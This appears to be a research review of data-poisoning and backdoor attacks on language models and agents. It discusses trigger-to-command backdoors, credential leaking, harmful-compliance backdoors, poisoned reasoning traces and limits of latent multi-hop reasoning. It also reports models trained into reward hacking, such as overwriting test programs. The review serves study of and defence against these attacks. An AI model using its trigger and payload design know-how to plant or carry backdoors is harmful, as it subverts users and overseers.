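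That makes the explanation plausible, but Hu and colleagues did not test it. They measured only whether the command appeared. They didn't ask their agents what happens at such a path, tell them that their training data might be wrong, or look for effects on other tasks, such as writing documentation for the path. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in models that had already been through post-training. Their results show that a stated fact can guide an agent's actions, but not that it would survive the training that creates the agent.

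A simpler explanation is that the models learned only which words go together. Each declaration put the trigger and the exact command in the same short text, so an agent could pass the test by linking the two without learning any rule. Meinke and Evans (2023) tested for this possibility in *Tell, don't show*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice, along with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements made advice about those parts only slightly more likely, an effect they compare to raising the chance of an answer from 1 to 3 per cent. On a similar task, the effect grew little between models of 330 million and 175 billion weights, and further tests showed that matching words could not explain such effects. A comparable control for the command would use documents that mention the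 trigger and the command together but deny that one leads to the other.

Other experiments show that stated facts do not always outlast post-training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about an AI that exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no examples of the AI doing so, and came to about 150 million tokens, compared with about 100 million tokens of poison in the agent experiment. After a minimal post-training that taught only the layout of answers, the model tried to overwrite the program that tested its code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model not trained on the documents. Realistic post-training removed this behaviour or reduced it to a level indistinguishable from zero, though weaker effects, such as a tendency to flatter users, sometimes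 remained.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that the effect of adding documents about AI to pretraining data depended on what those documents described. They added stories and articles about AI systems, making up about 1 per cent of the data, to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tested the models with questions that offered a safe and a harmful choice. After post-training, a model given documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model without added documents. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent before post-training, but afterwards that model also made fewer harmful choices than the one without added documents.

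Post-training has hardly any chance to correct a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains, whereas it has many chances to correct a general habit, because ordinary conversations bring it out. This may be why the command outlasted the habits in those two studies, but it can't explain why declarations outlasted demonstrations, since both used the same triggers.

Response patterns are also not always easy to overwrite. Two that Zhang and colleagues planted, producing gibberish and copying out the prompt, survived. Zhan and colleagues trained agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights to leak credentials, using examples in the format the agents would later use. Straight after this training, all three leaked credentials on every triggered test. Clean fine-tuning cut the rates to 8, 20 and 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 per cent.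 The demonstrations of Hu and colleagues never produced a rate above 0.3 per cent when measured the same way, on single attempts. Zhan and colleagues had an easier starting point because they added their backdoor to finished models, but their results suggest that the wrong format was a large part of the reason Hu and colleagues' demonstrations worked so poorly.

The declarations and demonstrations differed in both format and content. The declarations were also written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety among documents was a main reason implanted facts carried over to new tasks. A fairer test would use the same number of styles for both kinds of poison and add two datasets, one that states the rule inside a conversation and one that demonstrates the behaviour outside any conversation, for example in terminal logs. If the logs worked as well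 as the declarations, format would explain the difference. If stating the rule worked better in both formats, the case that the model learns something like a belief would be much stronger.

### A fixed command with changeable effects

This backdoor could do elaborate damage because the attacker can rewrite the script on the server at any time, even though the command the model learned stays the same. Hu and colleagues did not test payloads that the agent would have to compose for the situation, such as a command suited to what it finds on the computer or a subtle flaw fitted to the program it is editing. They are particularly concerned about the second because so many people now use coding agents.

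The trigger was equally simple, since the model only had to recognise the company's name in a path. Hu and colleagues did not test triggers that require a model to combine several pieces of information. The attack also took only one reply, so the agents never had to inspect a machine, remember what they found and choose a later action accordingly, as a multi-step attack would require.

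## Combining learned facts without writing out the steps

Researchers have mostly studied models' ability to combine information by teaching them ordinary, harmless facts and asking questions that require two of those facts.

Suppose a model is trained on one document in which Mara Oln is married to Piet Sand, and another in which Piet Sand comes from Turku. No document includes both Mara and Turku. "Which city does Mara Oln's spouse come from?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to get from Mara to Piet and then from Piet to Turku. Piet is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model doesn't write out the steps, it has to identify both Piet and Turku before it produces the first word of its answer.

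A two-hop question doesn't contain the facts needed to answer it, so the model has to recall them from its weights. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) explains that Berglund and colleagues introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning" in 2023 for the ability to recall facts from training that are absent from the prompt. Researchers now also use the term when a model connects separate things it has learned, for example when a model fine-tuned on insecure code describes its own code as insecure. Two-hop questions are a convenient test of this ability because each has one right answer.

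### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains like the one from Mara to Turku, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. The people were fictional, so no model could have met the answers during pretraining. For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts separately and the two-hop question with two kinds of answer, one with written steps and one without. These examples showed the models how to answer such questions. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. Every question came in 30 wordings, which gave

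(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, none did better than chance. Throughout training, the two open models' loss on the correct answers stayed about the same as their loss on shuffled answers, so they were not making partial progress either.

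The 450 chains used as worked examples made no difference to the immediate answers. In further runs with Llama, the accuracy of these answers stayed at chance whether or not the training data contained two-hop questions. The examples helped the model combine facts only when it wrote out its reasoning, which became much worse without them.

### Attempts to teach the missing step

One possible obstacle is the order in which the network stores the facts, since information passes through the layers only once. If the layer that links Piet to Turku comes before the layer that links Mara to Piet, the model retrieves Piet too late to use the link to Turku. But if the facts were stored in random order, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50 per cent instead of at chance. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea by training the first facts into the early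 layers of Llama and the second facts into the middle ones. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

The researchers also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity, here the spouse's name, in the tenth of its 32 layers while it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the people in the training questions but not for new ones. The researchers note that the signal also didn't reward the model for using the name to look up the birthplace.

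### Conditions under which models succeed

Llama could answer some new two-hop questions without writing out the steps if both facts had always appeared in the same training document. It may not have needed two steps, though, because a document that mentions Mara, Piet and Turku in that order teaches it to predict Turku directly from Mara. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance when facts about three other couples separated the two facts. It fell to chance when there were ten couples in between, although the model's loss still indicated that it had learned something.

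The original Llama, which was not fine-tuned on the invented facts, also answered some questions when the prompt contained those facts mixed with ten other chains. This test requires the model to combine facts but not to recall them.

The most informative success came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, such as a person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, Llama recalled the invented facts over 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps. If a correct answer requires both facts, Llama could have scored at most about 65 per cent, so it combined the facts in roughly three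 in ten of the cases where it knew both. No text had linked the fictional person to the language's creator, so Llama could not have memorised the answer.

This result rules out a general inability to combine facts internally. It also makes the earlier failure harder to explain, because the invented facts in this experiment came from fine-tuning too. The result surprised Balesni and colleagues, who left the explanation to later work.

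### Facts that have never served as a second step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on facts about abstract symbols. The model saw every fact separately, but its two-hop training questions used only some of them. Those facts are called "practised" in the table, which shows how the model did on new two-hop questions after long training.

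| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Not practised | Practised | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance |

Success depended on whether the model had practised the second fact. It could recall an unpractised fact when asked about it directly, but couldn't use it as the second step in answering a question.

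The reason seems to be how the layers divide the work. If someone asks directly where Piet comes from, the lower layers already find "Turku", and the upper layers only turn that result into a word. In the question about Mara's spouse, the lower layers find Piet, so the upper layers have to get from Piet to Turku, a step they don't perform for the direct question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the upper layers did little more than a fixed linear conversion for direct questions, but that two-hop questions required more complicated processing. When they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented in the network's internal form, accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch between the form a name takes as an answer and the form it needs to start a new lookup.

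This account fits both of their results. In the fully invented chains, none of the birthplaces in the test had ever served as a second step. In the mixed chains, the second fact was real, and the model had probably been trained on many texts that required using it as a second step. The invented fact came first, where practice matters less. The account remains a hypothesis, because it extends a finding from an eight-layer model trained on symbols to models with billions of weights. It could be tested by putting a real fact first and an invented one second. If the account is right, models should fail.

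Changing the network can help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a looped version that passes information through the same layers twice, so both steps can use whatever those layers learn about a fact. It learned to answer all four kinds of question. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) set a harder test, in which the bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training question. An ordinary looped network answered almost none of the test questions. They then designed three networks that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as a word in the input. Two of the three answered almost every question when trained to predict only the answers. However, language models learn to predict every token, and with that training accuracy rose and then declined, even though the network could still recall both facts.

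*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that supervising the intermediate states can also bring accuracy close to that of written reasoning. These remedies require control over the network's design or training procedure, which an attacker who can only add text to the training data does not have.

### Results on newer models

Larger models have become better at combining real facts, but it is difficult to tell whether they are reasoning or recalling an answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. It might also guess a country that is often the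 answer. The researchers therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training data.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, had models answer questions without writing any steps, and tried to prevent shortcuts by chaining unrelated facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time, because the questions have so many possible answers.

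| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's two-hop and three-hop scores fit a success rate of about 60 per cent for each additional link, since 0.6² is 36 per cent. At that rate it should have answered about 22 per cent of the four-hop questions (0.6³), so something else seems to limit longer chains. The network may not have enough layers.

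The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler after the question, consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. It raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Greenblatt notes a small chance that the Gemini scores are much too high, because the model's built-in reasoning can't be switched off and the workaround may sometimes have failed to catch it.

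Recall seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions. Models were also better at adding up several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length, in which each lookup depends on the previous one.

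Much smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models, transformers with 8 billion weights, were right about 50 per cent of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Llama 3 8B did better than chance on a similar test by Balesni and colleagues, but it had much more training. Its close relative Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 1-trillion-token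 models.

Large language models can now often combine two real facts without writing out the steps, and sometimes three. Models released since these tests may do better still. Greenblatt's questions all used facts that the models already knew from pretraining. In tests so far, models have failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents during fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have repeated those tests on the newest models.

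### Why final answers can be too little to learn from

Some multi-step rules are hard to learn for a reason unrelated to how networks store facts. The standard example is parity. Suppose each training example shows 30 random bits, and the answer says whether the number of ones in five hidden positions is odd. The learner has to find the positions. The number of possible sets is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 142,506

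A learner that has found four of the five positions still does no better than chance, because the fifth bit reverses the answer half the time. This is a serious problem for gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, because it relies on many small changes that each reduce the error a little. Almost no small change reduces the error in this task until the learner has found all five positions.

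Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 25 examples the expected number left is 142,505 / 2²⁵, or about 0.004. A program that checked every set against those 25 examples would almost certainly find the right one, but a network trained by gradient descent might learn nothing from thousands of examples. For a rule like this, the number of examples needed depends more on the training method than on how much information the rule contains.

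The task becomes easy if every example also shows the running result after each relevant bit. The first running result is simply the first relevant bit, so the learner has to compare it with at most 30 positions. The second result differs from the first whenever the next relevant bit is a one, which leaves at most 29 candidates. Over all five steps, the learner has at most

30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140

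candidates to check, and it gets credit for each position it finds.

### What the theorems prove

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved such a gap for inputs of d bits in which half the positions matter. Their intermediate results form a tree that starts with the parities of pairs of bits, and each higher result combines two lower ones. They showed that a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, can learn the task from examples that include these results. The number of training updates grows only as a polynomial in d, such as d² or d³.

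During training the network receives the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to use its own. Wies and colleagues proved that the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. For example, if a network gets each of 31 steps wrong one time in a thousand, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1 per cent of the time.

Without the intermediate results, the network's error stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d. This part of the proof applies only to full gradient descent, which uses all the data for every update. Language models are usually trained on small batches, and other researchers have proved that small-batch training can learn parity efficiently from specially constructed starting weights. An experiment suggests that ordinary training also struggles without intermediate results. A transformer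 the size of BERT, an early language model, learned the 32-bit task easily with them but had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps without them.

They also proved more generally that, with enough intermediate results, the recurrent network can learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these functions include some that no efficient method can learn from final answers alone.

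Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the theory to a simplified one-layer transformer. Their negative result applies to learners whose gradients contain small, possibly worst-case errors, and it assumes that the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to input length. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of updates is enough to learn parity. With polynomially many examples, the result is weaker and rules out success only within a particular polynomial number of updates.

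The same kind of transformer can learn the task in a single update if it receives the correct intermediate results as input. It can also learn while generating its own intermediate results, if the training compares them with the correct ones and a built-in check blocks steps that build on uninformative results. Learning this way takes log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, or five updates for 32 bits.

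In the experiments, which used 64-bit inputs with 32 relevant positions, a model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. Models solved the task when they received the correct earlier steps or generated their own steps with the check. Without the check, a model that generated its own steps got better at the steps but never at the final answer, because early mistakes spoiled everything after them.

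These theorems don't cover recalling facts or the example with five positions out of 30, which is only an illustration. Parity is also an extreme case, since many real tasks reward partial progress. Still, the proofs help explain why the extra training signal in the spouse experiment may have failed. In the parity tasks, each intermediate result becomes an input to the next step. The signal for the spouse's name made the name detectable inside the network, but nothing taught the later layers to use it, a problem that writing the name down avoids.

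### Learning the parts separately

Writing out the steps makes it easier for a model to combine what it has learned, but doesn't guarantee that it will. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. One copy practised single operations and another practised sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. The copy trained on single operations got better at those but hardly any better at sequences, especially those that mixed different operations. The copy trained on sequences improved at both.

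Part of the reason is that errors accumulate over a sequence, as they do over the tokens of an exact command. Training on single operations from a correct starting point also doesn't prepare a model for the states that arise partway through a sequence. The gap was largest when the model had to work through several branches and then merge their results. The copy trained on single operations was almost perfect at each one, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer.

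Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to combine two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Accuracy on the combined task rose with examples of that task, but usually fell with more examples of each task by itself, because the models often carried out only one of the two.

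### What this implies for backdoors

A backdoor could make a model answer in German whenever a message mentions someone whose spouse comes from Turku. If the model has to learn the marriage and the home city from separate poisoned documents, and has to answer immediately, the experiments with invented facts suggest that this trigger will be much harder to install than a name. More documents of the same kind might not help, since the loss in those experiments never moved away from chance. The same reasoning applies to a payload that depends on two such facts. These are inferences from experiments that used harmless questions and included no triggers.

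Combining two facts should be easier if the model already knows the second one well, such as the language people speak in Vienna. Llama's score of about 20 per cent on mixed chains suggests that a backdoor relying on this could work for some people and fail for others. Larger models may do better, because they are better at combining real facts.

An attacker can often avoid relying on the model to combine facts. If only 50 people meet the condition, the poisoned data can link each name directly to German, so the model has 50 simple triggers to learn. The model needs to combine facts only when there are too many cases to list or the attacker doesn't know them in advance. For longer behaviours, the results on separately trained operations suggest that an attacker would need to show whole sequences rather than rely on the model to assemble the parts.

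A model that reasons in writing before it answers can avoid the limit on unwritten steps, but its reasoning may reveal the trigger to anyone who reads it. The closest direct test of chained backdoors, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025), used this kind of model. Poisoned reasoning produced single false jumps between unrelated problems more often than chains of two or three jumps. These jumps were in the written text, so the result provides little evidence about how models combine facts internally.

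Nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoor whose trigger or payload requires the model to combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps. The experiment outlined earlier, with invented people, towns and languages, would test this. If the explanation based on practised facts is right, success on the "person" inputs should rise with more poisoned data when the towns are real, but stay at one in 20 when the towns are invented.

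## Poisoned reasoning traces in a reasoning model

A backdoor with several steps might be easier to teach to a model that reasons in writing, because writing out the steps avoids the problem that made the models fail in the two-hop experiments. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues tried to teach one in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They trained a model on three false links between maths problems, each in separate examples, and checked whether it would chain them. It rarely did, and its final answers mostly addressed the original problem even when its reasoning had moved away from it.

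### Three false links between four problems

The four problems are similar but not equivalent, and all ask for the last three digits of a product. In one, the product is the factorial of x (the whole numbers from 1 to x multiplied together). In the other three, it is the product of the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers.

In each poisoned example, the question and the final answer are correct. The reasoning between them starts on the right problem, then switches to another as if it were equivalent and solves that one instead. Some examples lead from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, some from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and some from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. Each example contains only one link, so a model asked about factorials would have to chain all three to reach Mersenne numbers. The trigger is the problem itself, in any wording and for any value of x.

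Poisoned examples are harder to spot when their answers are correct, because people can check an answer more easily than thousands of words of reasoning. Foerster and colleagues had another reasoning model look for logical inconsistencies. It flagged 64 per cent of the poisoned examples in one set, but also 44 per cent of the clean ones, because clean reasoning contains false starts too.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B on 1,000 clean reasoning examples plus 10 to 70 poisoned examples for each link. At the largest dose, the 210 poisoned examples made up 17 per cent of the data. The model trained on the full set ten times. The researchers then asked it 100 new questions about each of the four problems. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer as altered only if it dealt with a different problem from the one in the question.

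| Poisoned examples per link | Factorial to Fibonacci | Fibonacci to Lucas | Lucas to Mersenne | Two links (average) | All three links | All diverted traces | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 3% | 23% | 9% | 1.5% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| 30 | 24% | 30% | 22% | 6% | 3% | 24% | 6% |
| 40 | 27% | 49% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 31% | 5% |
| 50 | 74% | 65% | 71% | 5% | 0% | 58% | 12% |
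| 60 | 62% | 76% | 68% | 3.5% | 0% | 58% | 13% |
| 70 | 80% | 79% | 70% | 1.5% | 0% | 64% | 14% |

The 64 per cent figure understates how well the model learned the links, because a quarter of the questions were about Mersenne numbers, where the chain ends. The model could divert those traces only by following a link backwards, which it occasionally did although no training example showed it. Excluding those questions, 85 per cent of traces ended on the wrong problem.

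Fifty examples per link were enough to divert most traces. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed a similar number to learn the switch to German, although it was trained on each example only once. A maths problem in any wording is a less obvious cue than a fixed phrase, but it doesn't seem to have been much harder to learn.

Results were similar on two sets of programming problems. At the largest dose, the model diverted 41 per cent of traces on one set and 36 per cent on the other, altered 9 and 8 per cent of answers, and completed the full chain 2 and 3 per cent of the time. Poisoning had little effect on two of three standard tests of ability. On the third, the score fell from 43 to 33 per cent, but that test has only 30 questions, so the drop is three questions.

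### Why the links did not form a chain

Unreliable links cannot explain why the chain failed. At the largest dose, 83 of the 100 factorial traces reached Fibonacci numbers. When a question was about Fibonacci numbers to begin with, the model moved on to Lucas numbers 79 per cent of the time, and from Lucas to Mersenne numbers 70 per cent of the time. If it had followed the links just as readily in the middle of a trace, the full chain would have appeared in

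0.83 × 0.79 × 0.70 = 46 per cent

of the factorial traces. It appeared in none, and only three of the 83 went beyond Fibonacci numbers at all.

The training examples suggest a reason. After each false link, the poisoned reasoning solved the new problem from start to finish, so a model that imitated these examples exactly would jump once and then stay on the new problem. More poison of the same kind would strengthen both the tendency to make the first jump and the tendency not to make a second. This fits the table, where single links became far more common as the dose rose, while longer chains stayed rare.

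The missing chain is therefore only weak evidence that multi-step backdoors are hard to learn in written reasoning. It is closer to the result of He and colleagues, whose model was trained on single operations but hardly improved at sequences of them.

### Self-correction

Foerster and colleagues give two reasons why diverted reasoning so rarely altered the answer. One is that reasoning models notice inconsistencies and correct for them through further reasoning. At the largest dose, however, the model explicitly discussed the mismatch between the problems in only 17 of 680 outputs (2.5 per cent). In one of these, it wavered over what the user meant and then solved the wrong problem anyway. It also corrected itself less explicitly, by ignoring a false link it had just mentioned or by returning to the original problem.

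The gap between 64 and 14 per cent arises after the reasoning has ended on the wrong problem, when the model starts to write its answer. This kind of self-correction can't account for the gap, because a trace that returned to the original problem before it ended did not count as diverted. Self-correction therefore lowers the 64 per cent figure itself.

A model might still recover silently at that point. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for this in unpoisoned models. They inserted an arithmetic error into the reasoning and let the model continue. On primary-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong result in their reasoning but gave the right answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. The same thing happened on newly written problems,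 so the models were not just remembering published answers. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 43 per cent of the errors.

Silent recovery does therefore happen, but it was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. When these four models reasoned wrongly on ordinary problems of the same kind, they gave the right answer only 5 to 11 per cent of the time. The poisoned Qwen model also wrote its diverted reasoning itself, yet its answer usually did not follow that reasoning. At the largest dose, it produced 255 diverted traces but only 56 altered answers.

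The comparison is imperfect because models tend to make natural mistakes on problems they can't solve, so they have no right answer to return to. The poisoned model, however, could solve most of its problems. It got 73 per cent right at the smallest dose, where no traces were diverted. Even so, the contrast suggests that something besides ordinary self-correction kept it answering the original problem.

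Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted through reinforcement learning, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, it worked 84 per cent of the time after training on maths tasks. It worked more often when the model reasoned for longer.

### The link between reasoning and answer

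Foerster and colleagues' other reason is that the written reasoning only weakly influences the answer. Special markers in the output show where the reasoning and the answer begin. The researchers suspect that the model associated the false links with the reasoning marker and normal problem-solving with the answer marker. A few outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the model often switched problems at these markers. In a further experiment, the researchers added an artificial marker wherever the training examples switched problems. When they also put it at the start of the answer, the share of altered answers rose from 14 to 19 per cent, even though slightly fewer reasoning traces were diverted.

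Models without a backdoor can also disregard their reasoning, especially on easy tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a false step into correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time on primary-school maths, 22 per cent on general knowledge and 41 per cent on harder reasoning tasks. The last figure may be too high, because people who checked a sample found some right answers scored as wrong. In a small model trained for reasoning, the false step led to a wrong answer only 3 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

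A model has less need to follow its written steps when it can solve the problem without them, as was probably true of some questions in the poisoning experiment. For example, the factorial ends in three zeros from x = 15 upwards, so a model can answer without a long calculation. The product of the Fibonacci numbers also ends in three zeros from x = 15, so a model diverted from the factorial to this product could still give the right number by accident. The share of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of how far the false reasoning spread.

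However, the answer does not always depend more on the reasoning when problems are harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on correct solutions to school maths problems. The share of right answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5 per cent for problems with 15 operations to 31.6 per cent for problems with 23.

### What the clean answers taught the model

A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that every poisoned example showed diverted reasoning followed by the right answer to the original question. A model that learned this data perfectly would divert all its traces and alter none of its answers. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that such training should teach a model to disregard the poisoned part of its reasoning. If so, the 14 per cent of answers that were altered are a side effect that the training data tended to prevent.

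Models have learned to give right answers alongside bad reasoning without any attack. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on incorrect reasoning with correct answers still answered well. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

Another run by Foerster and colleagues directly supports this explanation. They changed the training answers for the link from Lucas to Mersenne numbers to match the diverted reasoning, and left the other answers clean. The model then altered 84 per cent of its answers to questions about Lucas numbers, while the rate for the other two links stayed at about 14 per cent.

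A reasoning model can therefore learn to alter its answer about as easily as its reasoning. It seems to have learned separately for each problem whether to change the answer, because following the reasoning on Lucas questions did not spread to the other problems. The run doesn't show whether the model used its own diverted reasoning to reach the altered answers or linked Lucas questions directly to answers about Mersenne numbers. Replacing the diverted reasoning with correct reasoning just before the model answers would distinguish the two.

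### Altered reasoning that affects other questions

Poisoned reasoning can change a model's final answers even when the answers in the training data are left unchanged. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, also changed only the reasoning in their training examples, but they tested the model on different questions. In most of their experiments, they altered the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 examples, all of them chemistry problems with correct answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B for three passes over the data.

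| What the altered reasoning promoted | Topic of the test questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An invented chemistry textbook | Learning materials for chemistry | 79% |
| A commercial VPN service, which hides internet traffic | Online privacy | 69% |
| A false definition of a chemical property | Chemistry | 43% |
| An exaggerated claim about the anonymity of VPNs | Online privacy | 22% |
| An unverified code library | Programs that collect data from websites | 98% |

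For the code library, the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples. The textbook never appeared in answers on other topics, so the topic acted as a trigger.

These rates are much higher than 14 per cent, although the training answers were just as clean and the model was trained on far less poisoned data. The most likely reason is that the clean answers were to different kinds of questions from those in the test. Foerster and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of problem it had been trained to answer correctly, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues trained theirs on chemistry problems and then asked it about textbooks, so no training example had included a good recommendation without the invented book.

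The book-title payload was also easier to learn than the false claims. An extra title can fit into an otherwise sensible answer, whereas a false answer about Mersenne numbers has to replace the correct one. The false claims contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and their success rates were much lower.

The model corrected itself mainly when there was such a conflict. When allowed to reason for longer, it still recommended the textbook about 80 per cent of the time. The success rate for false claims fell by 12 percentage points as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but it rose again at 4,096 and above. Between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, larger models were more susceptible. Three more passes of fine-tuning on clean data reduced the effect only from 81 to 80 per cent.

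Chaudhari and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that reasoning patterns carry over from one task to another. But the passages they added to the reasoning were about the target topic, even though the training questions weren't. The model could have learned to associate the textbook with chemistry books, much as the terminal agents learned a command from technical prose. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires the model to work through several steps to reach the payload.

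### Training reasoning and answers together

In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to use a fixed trigger to make chat models comply with harmful requests and write reasoning that led up to the harmful answer. They trained three models, each with 3 to 7 billion weights, in two stages. The first stage used 500 triggered examples in which harmless reasoning came before a harmful answer. The second used 80 examples in which the reasoning matched the answer.

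After both stages, the trigger produced the intended reasoning in 98 to 100 per cent of single attempts and a harmful answer in 90 to 100 per cent. Without the trigger, the models gave harmful answers at most 3 per cent of the time.

After the first stage alone, the models wrote harmless reasoning every time but gave a harmful answer 90 to 100 per cent of the time. This is the reverse of the maths experiment, where the reasoning went wrong but the answer mostly didn't. In both cases, each part of the output largely followed the training examples for that part, whether or not the reasoning and the answer agreed.

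The models had more trouble learning reasoning that changed direction than uniform reasoning. In one version, Chang and colleagues trained them to start with harmful reasoning, reflect on it and switch to harmless reasoning, but still give a harmful answer. The models reproduced this pattern in only 13 to 49 per cent of attempts, but 68 to 94 per cent of their answers were harmful, so harmful answers didn't depend on getting the reasoning right. The researchers suggest that the models mixed several styles of reasoning instead of settling on one.

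That may not hold for agents. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that their backdoor in coding agents almost stopped working when the poisoned examples left out the reasoning about the trigger and the payload.

### Which difference in design matters most

Across studies that used different models and payloads, the rate of altered answers clearly varied with the answers shown in the training data.

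| Experiment | Reasoning in the poisoned examples | Training answers for the kind of question tested | Altered answers in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, clean answers | Diverted | Correct | 14% |
| Foerster and colleagues, Lucas answers changed | Diverted | Altered | 84% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Promotes a product or claim | None | 22–98% |
| Chang and colleagues, first stage | Harmless | Altered | 90–100% |
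| Chang and colleagues, both stages | Harmful | Altered | 90–100% |

Answers changed most reliably when the training answers had been changed too, even if the reasoning was harmless. They changed least when the model had been trained on the right answer to the same kind of question. When there were no training answers, the result depended on how easily the payload fitted into a normal response. The run with changed Lucas answers is the best evidence, because it used the same kind of model and the same problems as the run with clean answers.

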